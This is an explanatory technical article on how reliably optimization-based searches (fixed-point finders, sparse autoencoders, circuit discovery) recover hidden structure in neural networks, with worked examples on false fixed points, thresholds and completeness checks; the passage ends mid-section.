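# How reliable are optimization-based searches for hidden structure in neural networks

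## What the three searches look for and how they can be wrong

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, billions of them in a large language model, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs suit the task. Engineers choose this procedure but not the method the network ends up using, so a network can perform a task well without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the network's internal computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists cases that most need evidence from inside the model, including detecting intentions that do not show in its outputs and checking claims that it lacks some capability.

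Fixed-point finders look for states where a recurrent network's activity stops changing. Dictionary learning looks for the features a network represents, and circuit discovery looks for the parts of the network that produce a given behaviour. In all three, a researcher defines a numerical objective, and an algorithm searches for answers that score well on it. There are usually far too many possible answers to check one by one, so the algorithm takes shortcuts and can miss structure that exists or return structure that doesn't.

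### Activations, states and components

When a network processes an input, each of its internal units takes a numerical value called an activation. The list of activations at one place in the network defines a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units.

A recurrent network keeps all its information from earlier time steps in a list of activations called its state. At each step, it applies the same update to compute a new state from the old one and the current input.

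Transformers, the design behind current language models, pass information up a stack of layers instead. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. These components read from the residual stream and add their outputs back to it, so the stream at any depth is the encoded input plus everything earlier components have added. It is therefore natural to draw a transformer as a graph, with components as nodes and a connection wherever one component's output feeds a later one.

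### Fixed points, features and circuits

A fixed point is a state that a recurrent network's update leaves unchanged. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, give an example whose state is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first changes at the rate (1 − x₁²)x₂ and the second at the rate x₁/2 − x₂. At a fixed point, both rates are zero. The second rate is zero when x₂ = x₁/2, and the first is then also zero only if x₁ is 0, 1 or −1. The fixed points are therefore (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The last two attract nearby states. The origin is a saddle, which draws states in along one direction and pushes them away along another, and it lies on the border between the two attractors.

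Algebra like this doesn't work on real networks. Sussillo and Barak trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, which makes eight possible memories, and then ran an optimizer from 600 states. It found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and most of the others were saddles through which the network switched from one memory to another. Nobody had designed these saddles into the network. The 600 runs may have missed other fixed points. The search also finds slow points, where the state changes very little per step but isn't fixed.

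A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activations might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A dictionary is a set of directions learned so that adding up a few of them approximates the network's activations. Researchers usually learn one with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs activations from a few active units, called latents. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per input. These methods assume that features are directions. Barez and colleagues treat that assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

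A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. For example, a language model given the sequence A B C … A B will often continue with C. Two attention heads can together produce this behaviour. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before. The later head, called an induction head, uses that record to find the position after the first B and raises the probability of the token there. Circuit searches look for such groups by ablation, which means replacing activations and observing what changes.

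### Local minima and restarts

An objective is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The graph is then shaped like a single bowl, and an algorithm that keeps stepping downhill approaches the lowest value from any starting point. The objectives in fixed-point finding and dictionary learning are generally nonconvex. They can have several valleys, so where the algorithm ends up depends on where it starts. It may end at a local minimum, a point lower than everything around it but higher than the best value elsewhere. The set of starting points that lead to one solution is called that solution's basin.

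Circuit discovery has the same difficulty in a different form, because it must either keep or remove each connection entirely. A graph with 100 connections has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets (about 10³⁰), too many to check one by one. A search that adds or removes one connection at a time can stop at a subset that no single change improves, even if a better one exists.

The common remedy is to restart the optimizer from new starting points and keep the best result. De Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, cites a benchmark by Fränti and Sieranoja in which 100 repeats of k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting data into groups, cut the share of wrong groups from about 15% to 6% on average. But on data with well-separated groups, even many restarts may not be enough.

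Restarts alone can't prove that a search hasn't missed a solution. If a solution's basin holds a fraction p of the starting points, r independent restarts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^r. For a basin holding 1% of starting points, 100 restarts miss with probability 37%, and it takes 299 to bring that below 5%. One of the stopping rules de Amorim reviews uses this calculation to fix the number of restarts in advance. But the calculation requires p, which is unknown for a solution that no run has found. If the basin holds one starting point in a million, 299 restarts will almost certainly miss it.

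*Multistart Algorithm for Identifying All Optima of Nonconvex Stochastic Functions* (2021) describes a popular restart method that is guaranteed to find every local minimum if the search runs indefinitely and the points where the objective is flat are at least some minimum distance apart. A recurrent network whose fixed points form a continuous line violates the second condition. According to *Iterated Local Search*, as problems get larger, the results of independent restarts cluster more tightly around a typical score, and random sampling becomes less likely to find the much better solutions that exist.

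Missing a minimum matters more for some tasks than for others. Someone training a dictionary needs only the best minimum, but a map of a recurrent network's fixed points is incomplete if the search misses even one basin.

### Missed and invented structure

A search can fail to report structure that is in the network (missed structure) or report structure that is not there (invented structure). Recall is the share of true items that the search reports, and precision is the share of reported items that are true. For example, if a network contains 100 true items and a search reports 60, of which 45 are correct, its recall is 45% and its precision is 75%.

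| | Truly present | Not present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 45 | 15 (invented) | 60 |
| Not reported | 55 (missed) | not counted | |
| Total | 100 | | |

Recall is 45/100, or 45%, and precision is 45/60, or 75%. Both figures are needed to judge a search, because it could achieve perfect recall by reporting every conceivable item, or perfect precision by reporting only one item that is certain to be correct. Recall matters most to someone who wants to claim that a mechanism is absent.

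Both figures also depend on what counts as a match. A learned direction rarely coincides exactly with a true one, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A stricter cut-off for this similarity lowers both precision and recall for the same dictionary.

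### Three sources of error

The simplest failure is optimizer error, in which the search stops at a solution worse than the best one for its objective. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two features, pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. In the right solution, each latent handles one feature and the loss is 0. In the stuck solution, the first latent responds to both features and the second never responds. The reconstruction is then (½, ½) for either feature, with a squared error of ½, so the loss over both features is 1. Small adjustments do not help because the first latent already gives the best available compromise and the second has no effect on the output. A new start, with each latent responding to a different feature, can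 reach a loss of 0.

Objective error occurs when the solution that scores best on the objective is not the true structure, so a better optimizer does not help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, about 11 of them active at a time, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents on average (an L0 of 5). The trained dictionary blended features that tend to occur together and had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it regardless of the starting point.

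The third source of error is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible answers satisfy the search criteria equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour without error. Each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways consistent with the activations, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. Dictionaries have the same problem, since Tang and colleagues exhibit solutions with essentially zero loss that recover none of the true features. The problem also seems to arise in larger networks, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits with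 different structures in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique. If it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, the existence of another explanation that does the same may be harmless. This argument supports using an explanation to predict or control the network, but it doesn't support a claim to have found the mechanism.

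More computation reduces only optimizer error. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, splits a learning system's error into a part due to the limited family of functions it can express, a part due to limited data and a part due to imperfect optimization. Unlimited computing time makes only the last part negligible. These categories don't match the ones here exactly, but the same limit applies. In the experiment with 50 features, extra restarts would only reach the wrong dictionary more reliably. In the XOR network, trying every circuit eliminated optimizer error but still left 85 answers. A researcher can also spend computation on training at several values of L0, but that changes the objective instead of searching harder.

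Of the three searches, fixed-point finding has the objective that best matches its target. The objective measures how fast the network's state is changing, and it is zero at every fixed point and nowhere else. Fixed points therefore always get the best score, and the network's equations determine which states are fixed points. The remaining errors come mostly from the optimizer, which can stop at local minima above zero or miss some fixed points. Even correctly identified fixed points may not explain the network's behaviour.

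### Error rates without an answer key

A search's error rate can be measured only when the true items are already known, and nobody has a full list of them for a real language model. Researchers therefore plant the items themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, a few common and most rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. Three kinds recovered 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%, but it recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common. The error rate depends on both the method and the planted features, so applying it to a real model means assuming that the real features resemble the planted ones.

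When the true structure is unknown, researchers use three substitute checks. The easiest is to repeat the run. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds often share fewer than half their features. When runs disagree, comparing their scores helps identify the cause. A run with a clearly worse score has an optimizer error, while similar scores suggest non-identifiability. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all share the same objective error.

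A null baseline applies the same test to a version that cannot have learned the structure. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of an SAE at random values, or held them close to random, and measured how interpretable the latents were. These versions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomizes the language model instead of the SAE and also finds similar scores for trained and randomized versions. A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that the features are real, although these results do not show that the trained features are invented.

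The remaining substitute is proof, which covers every case within its assumptions instead of a sample. Algebra proves that the two-number system has exactly three fixed points, and trying every circuit in the XOR network shows exactly how many match the network's behaviour on the inputs tested. Both methods work because the systems are tiny. For a graph with only 100 connections, checking every subset of them at a billion subsets per second would take about 40 trillion years.

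## Running a fixed-point search and rejecting false fixed points

A reported fixed point is easier to check than a feature or a circuit. Anyone with the network's equations can compute how fast the reported state is moving, and that speed is zero at a true fixed point. But computers round numbers, so the computed speed is almost never exactly zero. The researcher therefore has to choose a speed below which a state counts as fixed, and a poor choice admits false fixed points or rejects useful states.

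### The procedure

Let F(x) be the velocity of the state x. In a network that runs in continuous time, this is the state's rate of change. In a network that runs in steps, it is the next state minus the current one. Sussillo and Barak define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed. Since q is zero only at fixed points, an optimizer can look for them by minimizing it. Running the network until it settles would find only stable fixed points, and running it backwards would find only points that repel in every direction. Neither would find saddles, which account for most of the 26 fixed points in the 3-bit memory network.

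A search has six steps:

1. Hold the input constant, because a different input can give the network different fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. Every input had its own fixed point, which did not exist when the input was absent.
2. Run the network on its task, record the states it visits, and draw a random sample of them as starting points.
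3. Minimize q from each start. The optimizer needs the Jacobian J, a table of how much each component of F changes with each component of x. The toolbox that Golub and Sussillo (2018), in *FixedPointFinder*, describe computes these derivatives automatically for any recurrent architecture.
4. Discard every end state whose q is above a threshold.
5. Merge end states that are copies of the same point.
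6. Compute the eigenvalues of J at each remaining point. They give the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink.

In continuous time, a displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue's real part is negative. The two-number system from the previous section has rates (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₁/2 − x₂. Its fixed point at the origin is a saddle, with one positive eigenvalue (about 0.37) and one negative (about −1.37). The fixed point at (1, ½) is stable because both eigenvalues are −1. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the linear approximation can't determine whether the displacement shrinks, because that depends on the terms it ignores.

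For a network that runs in steps, researchers usually take the Jacobian of the update and compare the size of its eigenvalues with 1. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026) did this for a network that switches between brain-like rhythms. At one fixed point, a pair of eigenvalues had size 1.008, so a small displacement grows by 0.8% per step while oscillating at 27.7 Hz. When the researchers ran the network without input, starting from its average activity in that rhythm, it oscillated at 26.6 Hz. For a faster rhythm, the predicted frequency was 34.4 Hz and the measured frequency was 32.0 Hz. This check is useful because a low q shows only that a state is nearly still, not whether it shapes the network's behaviour.

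Stability can also come from the architecture rather than training. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent model, on image classification and finds that all its fixed points are attracting. The fixed points of an untrained copy are all attracting too, and the median size of their largest eigenvalue is just 0.05. Without this untrained baseline, a reader might have attributed the stability to training.

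### How a false fixed point arises

The optimizer stops where the gradient of q is zero. That gradient is JᵀF, where Jᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian. It is zero at a true fixed point, where F is zero. It can also be zero when F is not, either because every entry of J is zero or because the terms of JᵀF cancel. Sussillo and Barak expect cancellation to cause most of the false minima in large networks, since it is a much weaker condition than every entry of J being zero.

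Even in one dimension, minimizing q = F²/2 can lead to a point that is not a fixed point. Let F(x) = x³ − 6x + 9, which factors into (x + 3)(x² − 3x + 3). The second factor is never zero, so the only fixed point is x = −3. But q also has a local minimum at x = √2, where the slope of F, 3x² − 6, is zero. At that point F is 9 − 4√2, or about 3.34, and q is about 5.59, so the state is still moving quickly.

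At x = −√2, q has a local maximum that separates the two basins. An optimizer that starts anywhere to the right of this maximum and takes small downhill steps ends at √2. If the starting points are spread evenly between −5 and 5, about 64% of runs end at this false point. More restarts would make it more likely that at least one run reaches −3, but they would not change the share that end at √2, and the researcher would still have to reject those runs.

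This function is the core of a two-variable example by Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. They were looking for critical points of a training loss, which are weight settings where the gradient of the loss is zero. Their search is the same as this one, with that gradient in place of F. They call the places where it stalls gradient-flat, because the loss there is nearly linear along the direction of its gradient. In their example, the squared gradient at the false point is often several orders of magnitude below its starting value, so on a linear scale the run appears to have converged to zero. Only a logarithmic scale shows that it has levelled off.

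Frye and colleagues first tested the search on a linear network, whose critical points are known from algebra. They used Newton-MR, a method that repeatedly approximates the gradient as linear and moves towards where that approximation is zero. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ on the squared gradient, the points it found matched the known relationship between a critical point's loss and the share of directions in which the loss curves downward. When they stopped the same runs at 10⁻², the points were far from matching it.

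They then made the network nonlinear without changing the architecture or data. No run showed the sudden acceleration that Newton methods normally show near a solution, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger than with the linear network. In another experiment, with a small network trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits, 14 of 100 runs got below 10⁻¹⁰ and probably found critical points. Another 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and the remaining 58 in neither. One of the stuck runs had a squared gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, smaller than any the researchers saw while training the network.

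The cutoff also affected the conclusions. Earlier papers had used such searches to argue that neural networks have no bad local minima, and one of them accepted points with a squared gradient below 10⁻⁶. Frye and colleagues found that this cutoff fell in the middle of the values at which their own runs stalled. Their stalled points reproduced the pattern the earlier papers reported, while the few likely critical points did not. The earlier conclusion could still be true, but this evidence for it may have come largely from points that were not critical.

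These percentages do not carry over directly to recurrent networks. The losses of large networks are flat in many directions, which makes stalling more likely, and the Jacobian of a recurrent network's state may not have so many flat directions. But runs stall under the same conditions in both cases, and the same remedy applies. At the end of each run, the researcher can compute |JᵀF|/|F|. Near an isolated fixed point with an invertible Jacobian, this ratio is at least the smallest singular value of J, which is positive (it is the least that J can stretch a vector of length 1). If the ratio is close to zero while F is not, the run has stalled.

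### Choosing a threshold

In the one-dimensional example, any sensible threshold would reject the false point, since its q is 5.59. Slow points are harder to reject. Sussillo and Barak give a system with rates x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a) and x₁ − x₂, where a is a constant. Both rates are zero at a fixed point, so x₂ = x₁ and (x₁ − ½)² = −a. The system therefore has two fixed points when a is negative and none when a is positive.

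When a is slightly positive, q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), close to where the fixed points used to be. Sussillo and Barak call this a ghost. Both rates there equal −a/2, so q is a²/4. If a is 0.0001, q is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, and a search that accepts any minimum with q below 10⁻⁸ will report a fixed point in a system that has none.

That threshold is in current use. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) applied it in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* to networks that sort users' requests by purpose. Hawes and Nolan (2026) gave no numerical threshold in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, their study of a simulated agent that keeps track of its position. The table compares the choices in these two papers with those of Yamaguti and Nakamura and those in the original 2013 search.

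| Search | Starting states | Rule for accepting a point | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, 3-bit memory | 600 | q near a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ | Leaves out slow points that matter |
| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues | Over 25,000 | q below 10⁻⁸ | Counts slow points as fixed |
| Yamaguti and Nakamura | 6 per rhythm, near average activity | Squared speed below 10⁻¹⁰ | Misses fixed points elsewhere |
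| Hawes and Nolan | 1,000 | Speed "orders of magnitude below" normal | Readers cannot tell slow from fixed |

Having many starts does not make up for a loose threshold. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues state that they count slow points as fixed points, so some of the 5 stable points and 16 saddles they list for one 10-unit network could be ghosts. Yamaguti and Nakamura's solutions reached values below 10⁻¹⁸, far under their own threshold, so a false fixed point is unlikely. However, their six starts all lay close together, which is enough to find a fixed point near the network's average activity but not to map the rest of the state space.

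Hawes and Nolan's rule has some merit because it compares a point's speed with the speeds the network normally reaches. A fixed cutoff can mean different things in different networks. If each unit moves only 2% of the way to its target at every step, its speed per step is one fiftieth of its speed per time constant, and q is 2,500 times smaller for the same underlying motion. A relative rule avoids this problem, but others can't apply it without a specific numerical threshold.

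A researcher can also measure slow points instead of separating them from fixed points. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) describes searches from 1,000 states in each of two memory periods and includes slow points by definition. It then uses the average energy of those points, the quantity the search minimized, as a measurement. This handles slow points well because the result doesn't depend on calling them fixed.

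### Rounding error and duplicates

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, base their threshold on rounding error. For networks with the update tanh(Wv), where v is the state and W the weight matrix, they calculate an upper bound on the rounding error in each component of F. At a true fixed point, no component of the computed F can differ from zero by more than its bound. If any component does, the state is certainly not fixed and they reject it.

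A state that passes the test may not be a fixed point, because a ghost whose speed is below the rounding error would also pass. The bound is also partly empirical, since Katz and Reggia estimated the accuracy of the computer's tanh function from 65,536 sampled values instead of deriving it from the code.

They applied the test to networks of 10 and 64 units. Every point from their own search method passed by a wide margin. A standard search that minimizes speed returned a mixture of fixed and slow points, which shows that the problem occurs in recurrent networks. A clear gap usually separated the two groups, but in one 64-unit network, 86 points had speeds between one and about a million times the bound.

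Rounding also makes it harder to count fixed points, because two runs that reach the same one rarely end on identical numbers. Katz and Reggia treat two accepted points as duplicates if every component differs by less than 2⁻²¹ (about 5 × 10⁻⁷). They link every pair of duplicates and keep one point from each linked group. Two points farther apart than this can therefore still end up in the same group if a chain of duplicates connects them.

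This rule works for points located almost to machine precision but would fail after a loose search. A state with q just under 10⁻⁸ has a speed of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. If the smallest singular value of J is 0.1, the state may be 1.4 × 10⁻³ from the fixed point, nearly 3,000 times the duplicate tolerance. Different runs would stop at different places around the same fixed point, and the search would report them as separate fixed points. The duplicate tolerance must be larger than the error in the points' positions but smaller than the distance between separate fixed points.

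When the fixed points form a continuous line, no tolerance gives a meaningful count. With 600 end states spread along a line of length 1, the search would report about 600 separate points. With several million, neighbouring points would be close enough to link up, and the search would report one. The researcher should report a line instead, after checking that J has an eigenvalue near zero in the direction of the line (or near 1, for the Jacobian of a stepwise update).

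### Proving that a fixed point exists

A low q and a passed rounding test are both evidence, but neither proves that a fixed point exists. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem, a standard result in numerical analysis, can supply the proof. It uses three numbers calculated at or around the computed point:

- η is the length of the next Newton step, |J⁻¹F|.
- β is the most that J⁻¹ can stretch a vector of length 1.
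- L is a limit on how fast J changes from place to place near the point.

If βLη is at most ½, a true fixed point lies within 2η of the computed one, provided that the bound L holds everywhere within that distance. This is because Newton's method converges to a nearby fixed point when its step is short and the Jacobian is nearly constant.

Suppose a search for the zero of F(x) = x³ − 6x + 9 stops at x = −2.99. There, F is about 0.209 and its slope is about 20.8, so η is about 0.0100 and β is about 0.048. Between −3.1 and −2.88, the slope changes at a rate of at most 18.6, so L is 18.6. βLη is therefore about 0.009, well under ½, which means a true fixed point lies within about 0.02 of −2.99. The actual zero is at −3, a distance of 0.01.

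The test fails at the false point. If the search stops at 1.4142, the slope is only about −0.0001, the Newton step is about 29,000 long, and βLη is over two billion. Interval arithmetic can prove that there is no fixed point nearby; a failed test does not prove this. It calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and rounds each range outward, so the range always contains the true value. For x between 1.4 and 1.43, x³ lies between 2.744 and 2.925 and −6x lies between −8.58 and −8.4, so F lies between 3.164 and 3.525. That range excludes zero, so there is no fixed point between 1.4 and 1.43.

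We can also use intervals to prove that a fixed point exists. For x between −3.09 and −2.89, the slope of F lies between 19.05 and 22.65. Newton steps from −2.99 using all the slopes in that range land between −3.001 and −2.999. These points all lie inside the original interval, so a theorem guarantees that the interval contains exactly one fixed point.

In a real network, L is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain. For the tanh networks above, it has a simple upper bound, because the second derivative of tanh never exceeds about 0.77. If W stretches any vector by at most a factor of w, then L is at most 0.77w². With w = 2, L is at most about 3.1. If the smallest singular value of J is 0.1, the theorem certifies any state with q below about 10⁻⁶. If that value is 0.0001, q must be below about 10⁻¹⁸.

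No single threshold on q works everywhere, because the required threshold falls with the fourth power of the smallest singular value, and ghosts appear where that singular value is close to zero. Researchers who report q should also report the smallest singular value.

The test cannot certify points on a continuous line of fixed points, because J has no inverse there. It also needs a Jacobian that changes smoothly, which rules out networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In those networks F is linear within each region where the same units are active, so the researcher can instead solve for the fixed point directly and check that the solution lies in that region.

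### When slow points matter

A threshold strict enough to keep only true fixed points can also discard slow points that a network uses for memory. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to remember two numbers. Their search found only two true fixed points, but it also found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with q up to 10⁻⁴. The network stored the two numbers as a position on this sheet. The state does drift along the sheet, but so slowly that they had to simulate 1,000 seconds to map the drift, whereas a trial lasted about 30 seconds.

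They tested whether the slow points explained the computation by replacing the network with a series of linear systems, each taken from the nearest slow point. When a new pulse arrived, the linear systems stored it with a mean squared error of 0.0067 relative to the full network and moved the previous pulse into the older memory position with an error of 0.074. The slow points therefore explain much of what the network does, though they explain its memory of the older pulse less accurately.

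Sussillo and Barak argue that this should be expected. Few tasks need perfect memory, so training need not produce an exact fixed point when a slow one is enough. With noise, the two may be impossible to tell apart. The ghost with a = 0.0001 is a good example, since a state takes roughly 600 time units to drift past it. In a task that lasts 30, nothing in the network's behaviour would show that the point is not fixed.

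Reporting a slow point is an error only if the researcher calls it fixed. A researcher needs a true fixed point to claim that a network will hold a memory indefinitely, but not to explain a 30-second trial. A good report lists slow points separately, with the speed of each and how far the state would drift during a typical trial.

### Training noise

A search can also find a true fixed point away from where the network operates. Researchers often add random noise to recurrent networks during training, then remove it to look for fixed points. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found that networks trained with enough noise inside their activation functions often perform best when the noise is kept, and that removing it makes their outputs systematically wrong.

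A ReLU unit whose average input is zero illustrates the cause. It outputs zero without noise, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises its average output to about 0.04, because the unit passes upward fluctuations and blocks downward ones. Across a network, these shifts move the state around which activity settles. A noisy network has no true fixed points, so Eckstein and Srinivasan use "fixed point" to mean the average of the states it settles into.

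They computed these points with and without the effect of noise in networks trained to calculate simple functions, and converted each shift into a change in output. These changes approximately predicted the networks' errors at zero noise for each input. Networks with noise added after the activation function performed best at zero noise, so the problem depends on where the noise is added.

Anyone analysing a network trained with noise should test it with the noise removed before searching for fixed points. If its performance drops, the search should use the update averaged over the noise. A proof based on the noise-free equations would still be correct, but the fixed point it establishes could be some distance from where the network's activity settles.

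## Checking whether a fixed-point search has found everything

Proving that every fixed point on a list exists does not prove that the list is complete. This matters most for negative claims, such as that a network has no other state it could settle into. The usual evidence for completeness is that restarting the search more times found nothing new. Stronger checks exist, but each works only for some networks.

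### What restarts can show

Sussillo and Barak used 600 restarts on their 3-bit memory network. By the restart formula given earlier, that search had about a 55% chance of missing a fixed point whose basin held 0.1% of the starting states. Reducing that chance to 5% would have taken 2,995 restarts. If the network had ten fixed points with basins that small, 600 restarts would miss five or six of them on average, and the chance of finding all ten would be about one in 3,000.

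The Good–Turing estimate of the combined size of all the unseen basins is f₁/n, where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of fixed points that exactly one run reached. Computing it doesn't require knowing the size of any basin in advance. De Amorim's restart criterion for k-means is based on this idea.

To see why, take a fixed point whose basin has size p. The probability that exactly one of n runs reaches it is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the basin's size times the probability that n − 1 runs all miss it. Summing over all fixed points shows that the expected value of f₁/n equals the expected total size of the basins still unseen after n − 1 runs. This holds for any mixture of basin sizes.

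Suppose that three of the fixed points found in 600 runs turned up only once each. The estimated chance that another run finds a new fixed point is then 3/600, or 0.5%, so the next new one should take about 200 more runs. The estimate doesn't measure how many fixed points are missing, because that 0.5% could be one basin or 5,000 basins that each hold a millionth of the starting points. It can also be zero when a fixed point is missing, for example if the only unseen basin holds 0.1% of the starting points and every other fixed point has turned up many times.

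The estimate also assumes that the runs are independent. States sampled from the same trajectory often lie close together and fall into the same basin, so 600 of them may amount to far fewer independent starts. Unmerged duplicates make the estimate too high, because each is counted as a point found once. Readers can check all of this if the report lists how many runs reached each point.

### Billions of restarts on random networks

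The hardest test for restarts comes from the random networks studied by Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*. The state of these networks changes at the rate −x + J tanh(x) + b, where the weights J and the constant input b are random, and their activity is chaotic when the weights are strong enough. The researchers derived a formula for the average number of fixed points in large networks of this kind, and this number grows exponentially with the number of units N. For very strong weights and no input, it grows as about e^(0.26N). Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, that is roughly 300 billion fixed points for 100 units, too many to list with any practical number of restarts.

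Weaker weights or stronger input give far fewer fixed points, so a search has a chance. The researchers searched individual networks, mostly of 100 units, from 1.5 to 10 billion starting points each. They discarded slow points, removed duplicates and recorded how many successful runs, n, it took to find u different fixed points. At first almost every run found a new one, so n and u rose together. Later most runs repeated earlier results and n rose much faster. They fitted this curve with a function equivalent to

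n = A[(M − u)^(−k) − M^(−k)]

where A, M and k are constants chosen to fit the data. As u approaches M, the number of runs needed grows without limit, so M is an estimate of the total number of fixed points.

The totals they estimated in this way agreed well with their formula. This is strong evidence, because the formula doesn't depend on the search. But the formula gives an average over random networks, and no such formula exists for a trained network, so a researcher would have to rely on the curve alone.

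The curve can level off before the search has found every fixed point. For example, a network might have 100 fixed points that share 99.99% of the starting points equally, and another 100 that are each reached from only one millionth of them. After 5,000 runs, the search would almost certainly have found all of the first 100, but there is a 61% chance that it would have found none of the others. In that case, the curve would level off at half the true number. Stubenrauch and colleagues therefore describe a saturated search as having found a large fraction of the points accessible to their optimizer.

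They also found evidence of unequal basins. When they divided the fixed points into batches by order of discovery, the early batches contained too many points close to the origin. The bias was clearest where the search was far from saturated, as in a network with strong weights and no input. The first points a search finds are therefore not a random sample, so a researcher who averages some property over them, such as the number of unstable dimensions, may be describing the points that are easiest to find.

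The choice of starting points can add another bias. Most searches start from states that the network visits during its task, but in these chaotic networks the fixed points lie closer to the origin than the activity does. In large networks, the two occupy separate shells. Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth (2025), in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks*, avoided this problem by drawing starting points from a very wide random distribution. Starting from visited states is still reasonable when the aim is to explain the activity, because the nearest fixed points influence it. The paper describes them as partially attracting landmarks. However, a search that starts from visited states finds, at best, the fixed points near the activity.

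### Comparing two different methods

If repeated runs of one optimizer all miss the same points, a different kind of search may find them. Katz and Reggia developed one that follows a curve through the state space instead of starting again from random points. They choose a direction c and consider every state whose velocity F lies along it:

F(v) = αc

The states that satisfy this equation for some α, whether positive, negative or zero, make up the directional fibre of c. At a fixed point the velocity is zero, so the equation holds for any c with α equal to zero, and every fixed point therefore lies on every fibre. The equation has N components and N + 1 unknowns (the state and α), so its solutions usually form curves. The algorithm follows a curve in small steps and records a fixed point wherever α is zero. For networks with an invertible weight matrix, Katz and Reggia prove a limit on the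 step size that keeps the algorithm from jumping to another part of the fibre or turning back.

The two-number system from earlier, with rates (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₁/2 − x₂, shows both a strength and a weakness of the method. If c is (1, 0), the second rate must be zero, so the fibre is the line x₂ = x₁/2. Along this line, α equals (1 − x₁²)x₁/2, which is zero at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1. Following the line from end to end finds all three fixed points.

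If c is (−0.1, 1) instead, the fibre is the curve x₂ = 0.05x₁/(x₁² − 0.9). It goes off to infinity at x₁ = ±0.949, which splits it into three pieces, each with one fixed point. An algorithm that starts at the origin would follow the middle piece in both directions and find only the saddle.

Katz and Reggia compared their method, which follows a fibre, with a standard search that minimizes speed. On one network of 64 units, the fibre method found 694 fixed points that the standard search missed, and the standard search found 476 that the fibre method missed. All fixed points lie on the fibre, so the fibre method must not have reached the parts that contain those 476. Errors in classifying points can't explain the fibre method's lead of 218, since the 86 borderline points mentioned earlier would account for less than half of it.

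Either method alone would have missed many of this network's fixed points, and the two together may have missed some too. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times, and the same calculation can be used here. If the two searches found m points in common and each missed points independently of the other, the expected number missed by both is 694 × 476/m, which would be about 330 if m were 1,000. The true number would probably be higher, because a point that is hard for one method to reach may also be hard for the other.

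### A sum that a complete list must satisfy

For many networks, topology provides a check that doesn't depend on the search. If a network has F(x) = −x + J tanh(x) + b and none of its fixed points has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, each fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of unstable dimensions and −1 if it has an odd number. Attractors have no unstable dimensions, so they count as +1. The total over all the network's fixed points must be +1.

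The derivation has five steps:

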